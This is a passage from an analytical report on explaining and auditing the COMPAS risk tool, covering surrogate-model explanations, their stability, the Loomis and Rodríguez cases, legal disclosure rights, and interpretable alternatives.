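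| Measure | Ethnicity and sex | Age, priors and charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Lowest reliance among models that fit well | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Highest reliance among models that fit well | 1.56 | 3.61 |
| 95% confidence interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

At least one model that fits well ignores ethnicity and sex completely. At the other extreme, a model can fit well even though swapping the values of those two features between people raises its error by 56 per cent. Fisher and colleagues conclude that ethnicity and sex play between no role and a modest role in the score, and matter less than age, prior offences and charge. The ranges of importance for the two groups of features don't overlap, although their confidence intervals do slightly. In a separate check, a model trained without ethnicity and sex had a slightly lower error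 on new people than one trained with them.

This is better evidence than a single regression because it doesn't depend on which of many similar models a researcher chooses. But the upper figure of 1.56 is weak evidence about ethnicity alone, since sex may account for much of it. In ProPublica's regression on the violent score, the coefficient for being a woman was −0.729, larger in size than the 0.659 for being Black. The range also depends on the 10 per cent margin, because a looser one would admit more models. Applying the range to COMPAS itself still requires an assumption that outsiders can't check.

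### Direct and indirect effects

All these tests take the criminal record as given and measure what ethnicity adds to the prediction. They leave out any effect that ethnicity has on the record. Researchers who study cause and effect call the first influence the direct effect, which is how much the prediction changes if only the person's ethnicity changes and the record stays the same. They call the second the indirect effect, which is how much the prediction changes if the record becomes what it would have been for someone of the other ethnicity.

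Suppose again that police record half of the offences committed by Black residents and a quarter of those committed by white residents. A surrogate starts everyone at a 20 per cent chance of a higher-risk label, adds 5 points per prior, and adds 2 points for being Black. For a man who has committed eight offences, the calculation is:

1. If he is white, he has two recorded priors and a prediction of 30 per cent.
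2. Changing only his ethnicity raises the prediction to 32 per cent, so the direct effect is 2 points.
3. Giving him the four priors that police would have recorded if he were Black raises it to 42 per cent, so the indirect effect is 10 points.

If half the reference group is Black, a marginal Shapley explanation for the Black man attributes only 1 point to ethnicity. If the surrogate didn't use ethnicity, the attribution would be zero, but unequal policing would still raise his prediction by 10 points. The explanation would attribute those points to priors, without distinguishing them from the effect of more frequent offending.

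Recorded ethnicity has no direct effect on a COMPAS score, so ProPublica's ethnicity coefficient of 0.477 must reflect other inputs that its regression omits or measures badly, such as interview answers and exact age. The coefficient largely excludes the effect of unequal policing on the number of priors, because the regression compares people with the same number of priors.

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own analysis. They note that prior convictions for misdemeanours may predict risk reasonably well but also act as a proxy for ethnicity, because arrest rates for misdemeanours and drug offences differ between ethnic groups. But they count priors among the "admissible" features, so any use COMPAS makes of priors as a proxy appears in the range from 1.77 to 3.61, not in the range for ethnicity and sex. They also warn that a requirement to treat similar people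 alike becomes superficial if the definition of "similar" includes too many features.

Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica, by adjusting for age and priors, implied that a score based only on those two would be fair. But a researcher can hold priors constant to find out where a gap arises and still object to how police generated the priors. Their practical point is harder to answer. They doubt that any useful predictors of recidivism would remain without age and criminal history. Decisions might then depend on officials' judgement, which can also be biased and is no easier to inspect.

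### An example from mortgage lending

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, tried to measure both effects in a different field, using 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0 per cent of Black applicants and 9.5 per cent of white applicants. After adjusting for differences between neighbourhoods, the working paper estimates that ethnicity accounts for a gap of 7.9 percentage points:

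| Effect of ethnicity on refusals | Percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect, through applicants' finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

The largest indirect part, 2.4 points, came through applicants' debts relative to their income. Rajamanickam trained a model to predict refusals and explained it with SHAP, which attributed only 0.8 points to ethnicity. Treating that figure as the whole effect of ethnicity would account for only about a tenth of the gap.

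The exact split is doubtful. The data contained no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rates of approved applicants and the reasons lenders gave for refusing the others. The credit scores, which are meant to help explain the decisions, therefore come partly from those decisions. Rajamanickam also says that the method allows for hidden causes that affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. But it estimates the effect of finances with an ordinary prediction of refusals, and such causes would distort that estimate.

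The proportions can't be applied to COMPAS, which uses different inputs and excludes ethnicity. Estimating the indirect effect in Broward would require knowing what each defendant's record would have been under equal policing, which the data don't show.

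## Checking that an explanation is stable and faithful to its model

An explanation of a surrogate's prediction depends on choices unrelated to the defendant, including the software's random seed, the reference group, the type of surrogate, the explanation method and the way the data record age. If another reasonable choice changes the main reason given for the prediction, the defendant has little basis for relying on either explanation.

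A more basic failure is an explanation that misdescribes the surrogate. Checking that Shapley values add up to the right total doesn't rule this out, because swapping the values for age and priors would leave the total unchanged. For LIME, R² measures how well the explanation fits the surrogate, with 1 being a perfect fit. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports a median R² of only 0.55 on census data, with a fifth of the explanations below 0.5.

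A more direct test is to change the feature with the largest attribution, for example by reducing six priors to none, and see whether the surrogate's prediction changes. If it barely changes, either the explanation is wrong or another feature, such as youth, keeps the prediction high by itself.

### New random seeds and reference groups

The easiest stability check is to run the same explanation again with new random seeds. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, did this on four datasets about income, credit and diabetes, filling in unknown features from a new sample of 100 people each time. For a neural network trained on 45,000 credit records, two runs ranked different features first in 43 per cent of comparisons. On the two smallest datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. The attributions changed little between runs,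 but a small change can reorder features whose attributions are nearly equal. The order sometimes changed even when the model's prediction was confident.

A surrogate for COMPAS can avoid most of this. With only 32 sets of features, an exact calculation that uses all 3,373 people as the reference group needs about 108,000 predictions per defendant, which takes little computation. A study that samples anyway should report how much the attributions vary between runs, and shouldn't rank two features whose attributions differ by less than this variation.

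An explanation fails if two samples from the same reference group give different main reasons, or if it never names its group. Using a different reference group can properly give a different answer, because it changes the question. Some software replaces the group with a few average profiles, which makes repeated runs agree. But when Hwang and colleagues explained a decision tree for the credit data this way, the top three features differed from those found with the full group by more than a benchmark amount in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for random samples of real people.

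### Refitting the surrogate

The next check is to retrain the surrogate, with new seeds and on resampled defendants, and explain the same person each time. Hwang and colleagues found that on datasets of 392 and 988 people, retraining generally changed the explanations more than re-running SHAP did, but on datasets of about 45,000 it changed them less. The Broward sample is closer in size to the small datasets, so retraining probably matters more there than the explainer's seeds.

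Changing the type of model can change the explanation even more. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) used 24 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same yes-or-no predictions. The rank correlation between the two models' orderings of the features was below 0.5 in 35 per cent of cases, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means reversed orders. Two tree-based models usually agreed, but a tree-based model and a linear one often did not. The attribution for age can depend on the number of priors in a forest, but not in a linear model, where it is a fixed weight multiplied by the person's distance from the average age.

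Models that assign the same labels may still predict different probabilities. Marginal Shapley values depend only on a model's predictions and the reference group. If two surrogates have different attributions with the same reference group, their predicted probabilities must differ for some combination of features, perhaps one that is rare in the data, such as a 19-year-old with twenty priors.

Researchers sometimes retrain a model to make it fairer, which can also change its explanations. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, trained four kinds of model on COMPAS data with nine features. They then retrained each one under a constraint that brought the error rates for Black and other defendants closer together. These are the rank correlations between the features' average importance before and after:

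| Model | Black defendants | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Boosted trees | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.72 could mean that the first and fifth of the nine features swapped places, and that two neighbouring features did too. The order changed more for Black defendants in the forest, but more for everyone else in the other three models, so the forest's result is poor evidence of a general difference between the groups. The comparison also doesn't include a model retrained without the constraint, so some of the change may be ordinary variation from one fit to the next.

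Six of the eight correlations carry a significance mark, which means the test could not rule out, at the 0.01 or the 0.001 level, that the two rankings are unrelated. According to the original caption, the marks show that the rankings differ significantly, but the test can't show that. With nine features, a correlation has to reach about 0.80 to pass at 0.01 and about 0.90 to pass at 0.001. The forest's 0.72 fails at both levels, while its 0.87 fails only at 0.001. In a medical dataset with 210 features from the same study, a correlation of 0.76 has no mark, although it represents a larger change in the order than 0.87 does.

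### Keeping only what all good models agree on

If many surrogates fit equally well, a researcher could average their explanations, but the average can hide a good model that contradicts the rest. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, instead keep only the statements on which all good models agree:

1. Choose a type of model and a maximum error. Every model of that type within the limit counts as good.
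2. Check that all good models agree on whether the person's prediction is higher or lower than the reference.
3. Keep a feature only if its attribution has the same sign in every good model.
4. Rank one of the remaining features above another only if every good model does so. Otherwise leave the pair unranked.

For some types of model, the range of possible attributions can be calculated without training each model. For a random forest, the method is to train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that uses at least a certain number of them. Suppose there are only five trees, whose attributions for ethnicity are −2, 1, 3, 4 and 4 points. If a good forest needs at least three trees, the lowest possible average is 0.7, so the attribution is positive in every good forest. If two trees are enough, the lowest average is −0.5, so good forests can disagree on the sign.

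Laberge and colleagues applied the method to two men from ProPublica's article. One, a 22-year-old Black man with no priors and a misdemeanour charge, had a general score of 6. The other, a 54-year-old white man with three priors and a felony charge, had a score of 3. The surrogates were kernel ridge regressions, which base a prediction on how similar a person is to people in the training data. A model counted as good if its training loss, including a penalty for complexity, was at most 2 per cent above the minimum.

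The best-fitting model predicted scores of 4.9 and 2.5 for the two men. Integrated gradients, a method that tracks the prediction as one man's features gradually change into the other's, divided the 2.4-point gap among the features. In every good model, age was the most important feature and raised the younger man's score relative to the older man's. Being Black raised the score in the best-fitting model but lowered it in some of the other good models. The gap can therefore be explained about equally well without saying that being Black raised the younger man's score.

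The agreement about age is more informative than a single model's attribution, but it depends on the 2 per cent limit and the type of model. A looser limit could leave more statements undecided. The surrogates also predicted individual scores poorly, with a typical error of 2.1 points, and all of them lacked the interview answers. They could therefore agree and still be wrong.

Good models can also disagree about the prediction itself. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied this with data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built 78 simple scoring models that predicted with similar accuracy who would return to prison within five years, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models made the same prediction for about 70 per cent of these people, and two models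 picked at random agreed on about 91 per cent of them. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were near the cut-off.

However, the weights on individual features varied widely, so models that predict the same label for a person may yield different explanations for it. Singh and Castillo note that in earlier studies, models' predictions often differed substantially on benchmark datasets, including COMPAS. Predictions from their own models may have differed less because the models had to meet extra conditions, such as never lowering someone's risk for a worse answer.

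One proposal is to use the lowest risk that any of the models gives when a person's prediction depends on the choice of model. Castillo (2026) publicised the idea as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". Compared with a single scoring model trained for accuracy, the policy lowered the false positive rate from 43 to 28 per cent but raised the false negative rate from 17 to 31 per cent. It determines a person's label but not which reasons to give for it.

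### A second explanation method

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on models that predicted whether COMPAS had labelled a defendant high or low risk. The data covered 4,937 defendants and seven features. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning they ranked the features in partly opposite orders. A pair counts even if its methods agreed about most defendants, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of all explanations conflicted.

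Other measures in the study can overstate agreement. One is the share of features that two top-five lists have in common. Because there are only seven features, two random lists would share 71 per cent of their entries on average.

Some of the disagreement was predictable. Two methods based on the slope of the prediction agreed closely with each other, as did two that multiply a slope by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. But the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other because they measure different things, as LIME's slopes and Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and treat unknown features in the same way. If the methods meet these conditions and still disagree, at least one of the calculations is probably inaccurate.

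Data scientists rarely resolve disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations of the COMPAS neural network and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Always using SHAP would avoid having to choose between methods, but the newer results show that SHAP's explanations can also change after re-running or refitting.

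### Recoding age and priors

The choice of age bands can also affect the explanation. Patel tested this on UCI Adult, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The test used a random forest trained on exact ages. Patel then replaced each age with the midpoint of its band, using three, five or ten bands, and explained the forest's predictions for the same 120 people.

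Patel found that changing the coding typically shifted SHAP's attribution for age 2.4 to 59 times as much as re-running the explanation did. LIME's attribution changed by more than its run-to-run variation in only two of the six codings. The order of the features barely changed, and for the typical person the top three stayed the same. At most 6 per cent of people got a different predicted class.

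Part of the change in SHAP's results was justified, because the forest received different ages. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was assigned an age of 29. In the Broward data, that would give a 19-year-old and a 35-year-old the same age, although the violent score falls most steeply with age among the youngest adults. The stable order in the census data is therefore little reassurance about COMPAS surrogates.

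To test whether a COMPAS surrogate's explanations are stable, researchers can retrain it with exact ages, with ProPublica's three age bands and with narrower bands for young people, and also vary how prior offences are grouped. People aged 24 and 25 are good test cases because ProPublica's bands separate them. If the versions fit the scores about equally well but the main reasons for a defendant's score differ, the coding is determining the explanation.

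### Whether explanations are worse for one ethnic group

An explanation method that is stable on average may still be less reliable for some groups. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, cite 2020 work by Begley and colleagues in reporting that explanation quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities. If the cause is a lack of data, Hispanic defendants in Broward would get worse explanations than Black defendants, who are the largest group, and White defendants might get slightly worse ones too.

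The COMPAS figures from Anderson and Visweswaran don't settle whether explanations are less reliable for one group than another. The direction of the difference varies between models, and the figures measure how much a fairness constraint changed the order of the features, not whether the explanations were accurate. A better test would count how often refitting the model changes the main reason in each group, comparing people with similar ages, records and predictions. Without that matching, one group's explanations might look less stable only because more of its members have nearly equal attributions for age and prior offences.

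Explanations can also be equal in quality without being the same. Popoola and Sheppard call explanations fair if they don't depend on ethnicity among people who are alike in the relevant respects. But if a surrogate adds 10 points for being Black, accurate explanations of its scores for a Black man and an otherwise identical white man have to differ. Those explanations would fail the definition because of a fault in the surrogate.

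### A worked checklist

Suppose a surrogate model gives a 24-year-old man with six prior offences a 78 per cent chance of a high risk score for violence, compared with an average of 45 per cent. In the first explanation, his prior offences are the main reason. The figures below are invented and in percentage points.

| Check | Age | Priors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, with 100 sampled people | +15 | +17 | Priors lead |
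| New seed, with another 100 people | +17 | +15 | Age leads, so sampling affects the order |
| Everyone in the data as the reference group | +16 | +15 | No sampling, but the lead is tiny |
| Only people aged 20 to 29 as the reference group | +3 | +17 | Explains why he is above others of his age |
| 50 refits on resampled data | +10 to +21 | +9 to +20 | Both always positive, but the order varies |
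| Conditional instead of marginal Shapley values | +14 | +17 | Priors lead when unknown features are filled in differently |
| Age in three bands, surrogate retrained | +20 | +11 | Age leads |

To test faithfulness, the researcher changes the defendant's number of prior offences to zero, which lowers the surrogate's prediction to 50 per cent. The researcher then restores the prior offences and changes the defendant's age to 40, which lowers the prediction to 48 per cent. Both features therefore affect the surrogate's prediction.

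The explanation he receives should say that his age and his record both raised the surrogate's prediction compared with everyone in the data, but that it is undecided which raised it more. If even one well-fitting surrogate had given his prior offences a negative attribution, then by the standard Laberge and colleagues use, the explanation could not say that his record raised the prediction either.

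## Judging what explanations can establish about the deployed tool

An explanation can pass every check for stability and faithfulness and still describe only the surrogate model. If an auditor writes that "age and prior offences made this man high risk", the sentence could be about the surrogate, the COMPAS formula, the score the man received, or a court's decision to keep him in jail. Each claim needs different evidence, and the public Broward data fully support only the claim about the surrogate.

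### Four claims and the evidence for them

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed | What the public data supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate | The model gives him a high prediction mainly because of his age and priors | The model, the reference group and the results of the usual checks | Everything |
| The COMPAS formula | COMPAS gives younger people higher scores | The formula, or the software and permission to change one input at a time | Scores, ages and part of the criminal history, which reveal some of the formula if certain assumptions hold |
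| The score he received | His 8 came mainly from his age and priors | His own inputs, the formula and the table that converts raw scores to deciles | His score, an approximate age and a record that may contain errors |
| The court's decision | The judge detained him because of the 8 | The judge's reasons, the other evidence at the hearing, and decisions about similar people with different scores | Dates in jail, but no reasons |

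Knowing the formula would not be enough to explain a defendant's score, because someone may have entered the wrong age or left out an arrest. Even a correct explanation of the score would not explain the judge's decision, because the judge may have ignored the score. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan examine why officials so often fail to use risk tools consistently.

Even perfect explanations of a tool's scores can miss disparities that arise from how judges respond to them. Kentucky uses the Public Safety Assessment, which has a published formula. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study by Megan Stevenson, who found that the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates seemed to grow after the state adopted the tool. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The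 gap grew because judges in different counties responded to the scores differently.

### How a good surrogate can give the wrong reason

A hypothetical risk tool ignores age and labels defendants high risk if they have no job and low risk if they have one. Half the defendants are under 25, and 80 per cent of this younger half have no job, compared with 20 per cent of the older half. An outsider who can see defendants' ages but not their employment trains a surrogate, which predicts an 80 per cent chance of a high-risk label for younger defendants and a 20 per cent chance for older ones.

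The average prediction is 50 per cent, so a Shapley explanation for a 22-year-old attributes 30 percentage points to his age. This attribution is correct for the surrogate whatever the random seed, but it is wrong for the tool, because the tool would give him the same label at 42.

A reader could not detect a problem from the surrogate's fit, because its ROC-AUC of 0.80 is almost the same as the 0.82 that Vuk and colleagues' forests reached on the violent score.

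Northpointe says COMPAS does use age, so the example is extreme. But if youth itself adds half a point to the real score and young people's interview answers add another half on average, a surrogate model without those answers will attribute a whole point to youth. Rudin and colleagues therefore reject the estimates that Tan and colleagues (2018) made in an earlier attempt to explain COMPAS, although they think that attempt probably used the right form of model, a sum of separate curves for each feature.

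Running the same questionnaire through COMPAS twice, changing only the age from 22 to 42, would show directly what age contributes to the score, but this requires access to the software. Explanations call for some caution even with full access to a model. Popoola and Sheppard note that someone can build a model so that its explanations hide what it relies on.

### What Glenn Rodríguez needed

Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole in July 2016, and the parole board explained that COMPAS had ranked him "high risk". He had spent 26 years in prison in New York for a crime that left an employee dead. According to Washington Monthly, he had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, volunteered with a youth programme for 11 years and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. He also had a job and a home waiting for him.

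One man noticed an error in his COMPAS form only after the board had refused him parole. Rudin and colleagues report that finding the error did not help him, because he couldn't show that it had affected his score.

For example, suppose a prisoner has a raw score of −1.30, and in the local conversion table decile 7 starts at −1.70 and decile 8 at −1.40. He is in decile 8, which is labelled high risk. A wrong answer on his form has added one point to one of his subscales. If the formula multiplies that subscale by 0.05, correcting the answer lowers his raw score to −1.35 and he stays in decile 8. If it multiplies the subscale by 0.30, the correction lowers his score to −1.60 and he moves to decile 7, which is labelled medium risk. He can see the wrong answer but not the weight or the table, so he can't tell whether correcting it would change his label.

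A surrogate model would not help a defendant who disputes an answer in his COMPAS assessment. The five features usually used don't include that answer, so correcting it would not change the surrogate's prediction.

A defendant in this position needs the inputs, the formula and a way to recompute the score. Recomputing alone would settle a dispute over one answer, since an official could enter the correction and print the new score without disclosing anything secret. But the defendant would need the formula to know which errors are worth disputing, or to check whether the software had applied it correctly.

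Rudin and colleagues quote a reply in which Northpointe says that "every agency using these instruments already has full access" to the risk variables, logic and scoring processes. They point out that "agency" does not include the person being scored. Formal access also does not mean that officials understand the score. Washington Monthly reports that the parole board knew no more than Rodríguez did about how COMPAS had calculated his score.

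### Long records with low scores

Errors can also lower a score. Rudin and colleagues list 17 people in the Broward records who had violence risk scores of 1 to 4 despite long or serious criminal histories. The charges in these examples are not convictions. One person who scored 1 had nine earlier arrests, with charges that included attempted murder, and was later charged with kidnapping and armed sexual battery. Another who scored 1 had 28 earlier charges, 11 of them for robbery with a deadly weapon. A third, with 24 arrests and a murder charge, scored 3.

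Rudin and colleagues argue that missing information can explain a score that looks too high but not one that looks too low. A man with a short record may have an 8 because of interview answers that outsiders can't see. But in Northpointe's published formula, only the two age terms can lower a score, so a good job or a finished drug programme cannot cancel out a long record. They therefore suspect errors in the inputs when a score looks too low.

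That is plausible, but the public data allow two other explanations. Age may account for some of the low scores. Rudin and colleagues think scores barely change with age among older people, but on their reconstructed curve a 60-year-old starts about 1.7 raw points below a 23-year-old, and their list doesn't give ages. ProPublica's matching errors may account for other low scores. At the error rate ProPublica estimated, about 440 of the 11,757 people scored before trial have the wrong record attached, and a search for the most unusual combinations of record and score would tend to find them. Rudin and colleagues accept that they can't tell where the errors arose, or whether all of these scores are errors.

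In the quoted replies, Northpointe doesn't discuss these people. Its general objection, that COMPAS counts arrests and not charges, does little to explain their scores, since most of the 17 had at least seven arrests.

Another low score in the data results from the tool's design. A person charged with kidnapping who had no earlier offences received a violent score of 1, because that score ignores the current charge. A judge who doesn't know this could take the 1 as an assessment of the whole case.

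Rudin and colleagues also argue that a long questionnaire makes mistakes almost inevitable, suggesting that a 1 per cent error rate across more than 100 questions could put several wrong entries on almost every form. This overstates the problem. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 75 per cent of 137-item forms would have at least one mistake and about 40 per cent would have two or more. The subscales behind the violent score use only 26 items, and about 23 per cent of people would have a mistake among those. That is still many people, and they would have no way to check whether the mistake mattered.

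### The *Loomis* case

The leading American ruling on these issues came from the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent risk. It also included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

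The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences came to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible 17 and a half years.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. He said that he could not check the accuracy of the information used to sentence him because the formula was secret. He also argued that the use of a prediction drawn from group data denied him a sentence based on his own case, and that COMPAS wrongly took his sex into account. An expert witness for Loomis said that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

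The state answered, in the summary given by Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, that Loomis had seen his scores and the individual answers and could have challenged any mistakes. The court ruled against him. It held that judges may consider COMPAS if other factors support the sentence and the score doesn't decide the matter. They may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The court also required every sentencing report with COMPAS scores to warn the judge that:

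- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores come from group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
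- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

The warnings are accurate and useful, but they are the same for everyone, so a judge can't learn from them which facts raised a particular defendant's score or whether any of those facts are wrong. The argument that Loomis could check his answers also looks weaker given the Rodríguez case, because Rodríguez found a mistake and still couldn't establish its effect.

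The evidence about the sentencing decision itself was thin. The trial judge later explained that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right, but a judge defending his own sentence is poorly placed to know. Commenting on the ruling in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin said that a score may not be "determinative", but that, other things being equal, a high one will make a person much less likely to avoid prison.

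Rudin and colleagues cite the law professor Brandon Garrett, who found it ironic that the court's decision relied on judges to discount the score where appropriate, even though judges know no more than defendants about how COMPAS calculates it. A judge who learns that a defendant has joined a drug programme can't tell whether that should outweigh the other factors without knowing how much those factors contributed to the score.

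### What the law now gives defendants

Under *Loomis*, defendants in Wisconsin get a set of warnings but no right to the formula. In the New York lawsuit *Flores v. Stanford*, people serving life terms for crimes they committed before they were 18 sued the parole board, including its chair, Tina Stanford, in March 2018. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), they allege that board members rely on COMPAS without knowing whether or how it accounts for the reduced blame of juveniles. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing.

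Trade secrecy need not prevent a defendant's expert from examining a formula. In patent cases, American courts often order a company to hand over secret source code under a protective order, which limits who may see it. Criminal courts could do the same, but they often accept the claim of secrecy and consider the tool's output anyway.

Idaho requires more disclosure than most states. A 2019 law requires makers of pretrial risk tools to open the data behind them to public inspection, and it lets defendants review all the calculations behind their own scores. Makers can't use trade secrecy to block these requests. The law would give a defendant nearly everything that Rodríguez lacked, but it applies only to pretrial tools in Idaho.

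Most American guidance from 2025 and 2026 is addressed to agencies and gives defendants no new rights. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems and offer people a way to appeal, but its memorandum doesn't bind county jails or state courts. A task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, published five principles in October 2025 (*National Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Guiding Principles*). Based on these principles, the council's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) advises agencies to have outside experts validate a tool instead of trusting the vendor, write audit rights into contracts, reassess the tool at least once a year, and let staff override it. The council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) apply this advice to hypothetical cases, including tools that classify prisoners.

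Audit rights could matter a great deal to defendants, because an agency that can audit a tool may also be able to recompute a disputed score. But the framework is voluntary, and agencies can adapt it. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) considers which public bodies could apply such standards, and favours coordination between federal, state and local government. In its national AI framework of March 2026, the White House calls instead for federal policy that overrides state AI laws. If Congress passed such a law, the effect on state laws like Idaho's would depend on its wording.

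The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general right to an explanation, although it does not apply to defendants in Florida. When an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 lets that person ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the risk that a person will reoffend.

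This right would help someone find out whether a court relied on a score, but it doesn't expressly entitle them to the formula or a recalculation. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind, so defendants may have to wait longer before they can rely on the right.

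### Replacing the secret model with an open one

Rudin and colleagues would prefer courts to stop using secret models rather than try to explain them. They give an example produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. It predicts a new arrest for anyone who meets at least one of these conditions, and no arrest for everyone else:

- male and aged 19 or 20;
- aged 21 or 22, with two or three priors;
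- more than three priors.

A 23-year-old man with four priors can see why the model predicts that he will be arrested, and that the prediction should change if one of those priors belongs to somebody else. The model's faults are just as easy to see. Among people with no record, it predicts an arrest for a man of 19 but not for a man of 18 or a woman of 19. Rudin and colleagues offer it as a model that people can criticise because they can read it, but they don't recommend using it.

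Simple models of this kind are about as accurate as COMPAS in Broward. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It correctly predicted whether people would be arrested again within two years 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. Predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

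Equivant objected that the study had no independent sample on which to validate its models. The objection has some force because the people Dressel and Farid used to test their formula came from the same county and years as those they used to fit it, even though the two groups were separate. This gave the formula an advantage over COMPAS, which Northpointe did not build from these records.

Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison, predicting six kinds of reoffending over six months and two years in both Broward and Kentucky, with models simple enough to print as a table or a few graphs. Several of these did as well as complex machine-learning models and better than COMPAS. But models trained in one place tended to do worse in the other, which supports equivant's point about local samples. It also favours open models, because an agency can retrain a simple model on its own records. The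 Broward results come from only 1,954 people, so small differences between models there mean little.

Commenting on Rudin and colleagues' work, Chouldechova argued that openness may have to be traded against other kinds of fairness, and that unrepresentative data can be as hard to detect behind a simple model as behind a complex one. Rudin and colleagues replied that many different models usually predict about equally well, so one of them may be both simple and fair. That reply addresses the trade-off better than it addresses the data problem. A reader of the CORELS list can see that a fourth prior matters, but not whether police would have recorded that prior for a white man.

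Greg Ridgeway, another commentator, objected that COMPAS also assesses needs. A prison can't use a three-line rule to identify which inmates would benefit from drug treatment. This is a good reason to keep some kind of needs interview, but not to keep the risk formula secret. Northpointe could also argue that secrecy protects its investment in the tool. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024) finds no evidence that a system's performance depends on keeping its workings secret from the public. Northpointe may be moving towards openness, since Rudin and colleagues understood from its reply that it was trying to make its model public under a patent.

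Typing errors can also affect open tools. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history wrongly into a simple scoring system, and the court released him. He was then accused of killing a bystander. But if a form has three inputs, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, only about 3 per cent of forms would contain a mistake, and a defence lawyer or prosecutor could check a form in a minute.

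A points system can also help a judge decide how much weight to give a new job or a treatment programme, if the judge can see, for example, that age added three points and prior offences two. Publishing the formula doesn't guarantee this, because someone still has to tell the judge how many points each factor added in the case at hand.

### How people respond to explanations

Even a correct explanation can lead readers to the wrong conclusion. In *Explaining Models*, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 160 people predictions about individual defendants from a model trained on the Broward data. Participants judged how fair a prediction was after seeing one of four kinds of explanation: how much each feature counted in the model, how people in the same categories had fared, similar past cases, or changes to the defendant's details that would have altered the prediction.

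Participants' judgements of fairness depended partly on the kind of explanation and partly on their existing views about whether algorithms can be fair. They tended to regard predictions as less fair when the explanation relied on similar cases. Explanations that listed what would have changed the result were better at exposing an unfair individual prediction, for example when a different ethnicity would have changed it. General descriptions of the model gave people more confidence in it. An agency could therefore make the same model look fairer or less fair by choosing how to explain it.

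Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped people notice when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a proxy. Explanations also tended to make people agree more with a biased model. Telling people how the proxy was related to the protected characteristic reduced the problem. Ethnicity isn't an input to COMPAS, so an explanation of a score would never list it. Readers would need to be told separately how prior arrests and employment differ between ethnic groups.

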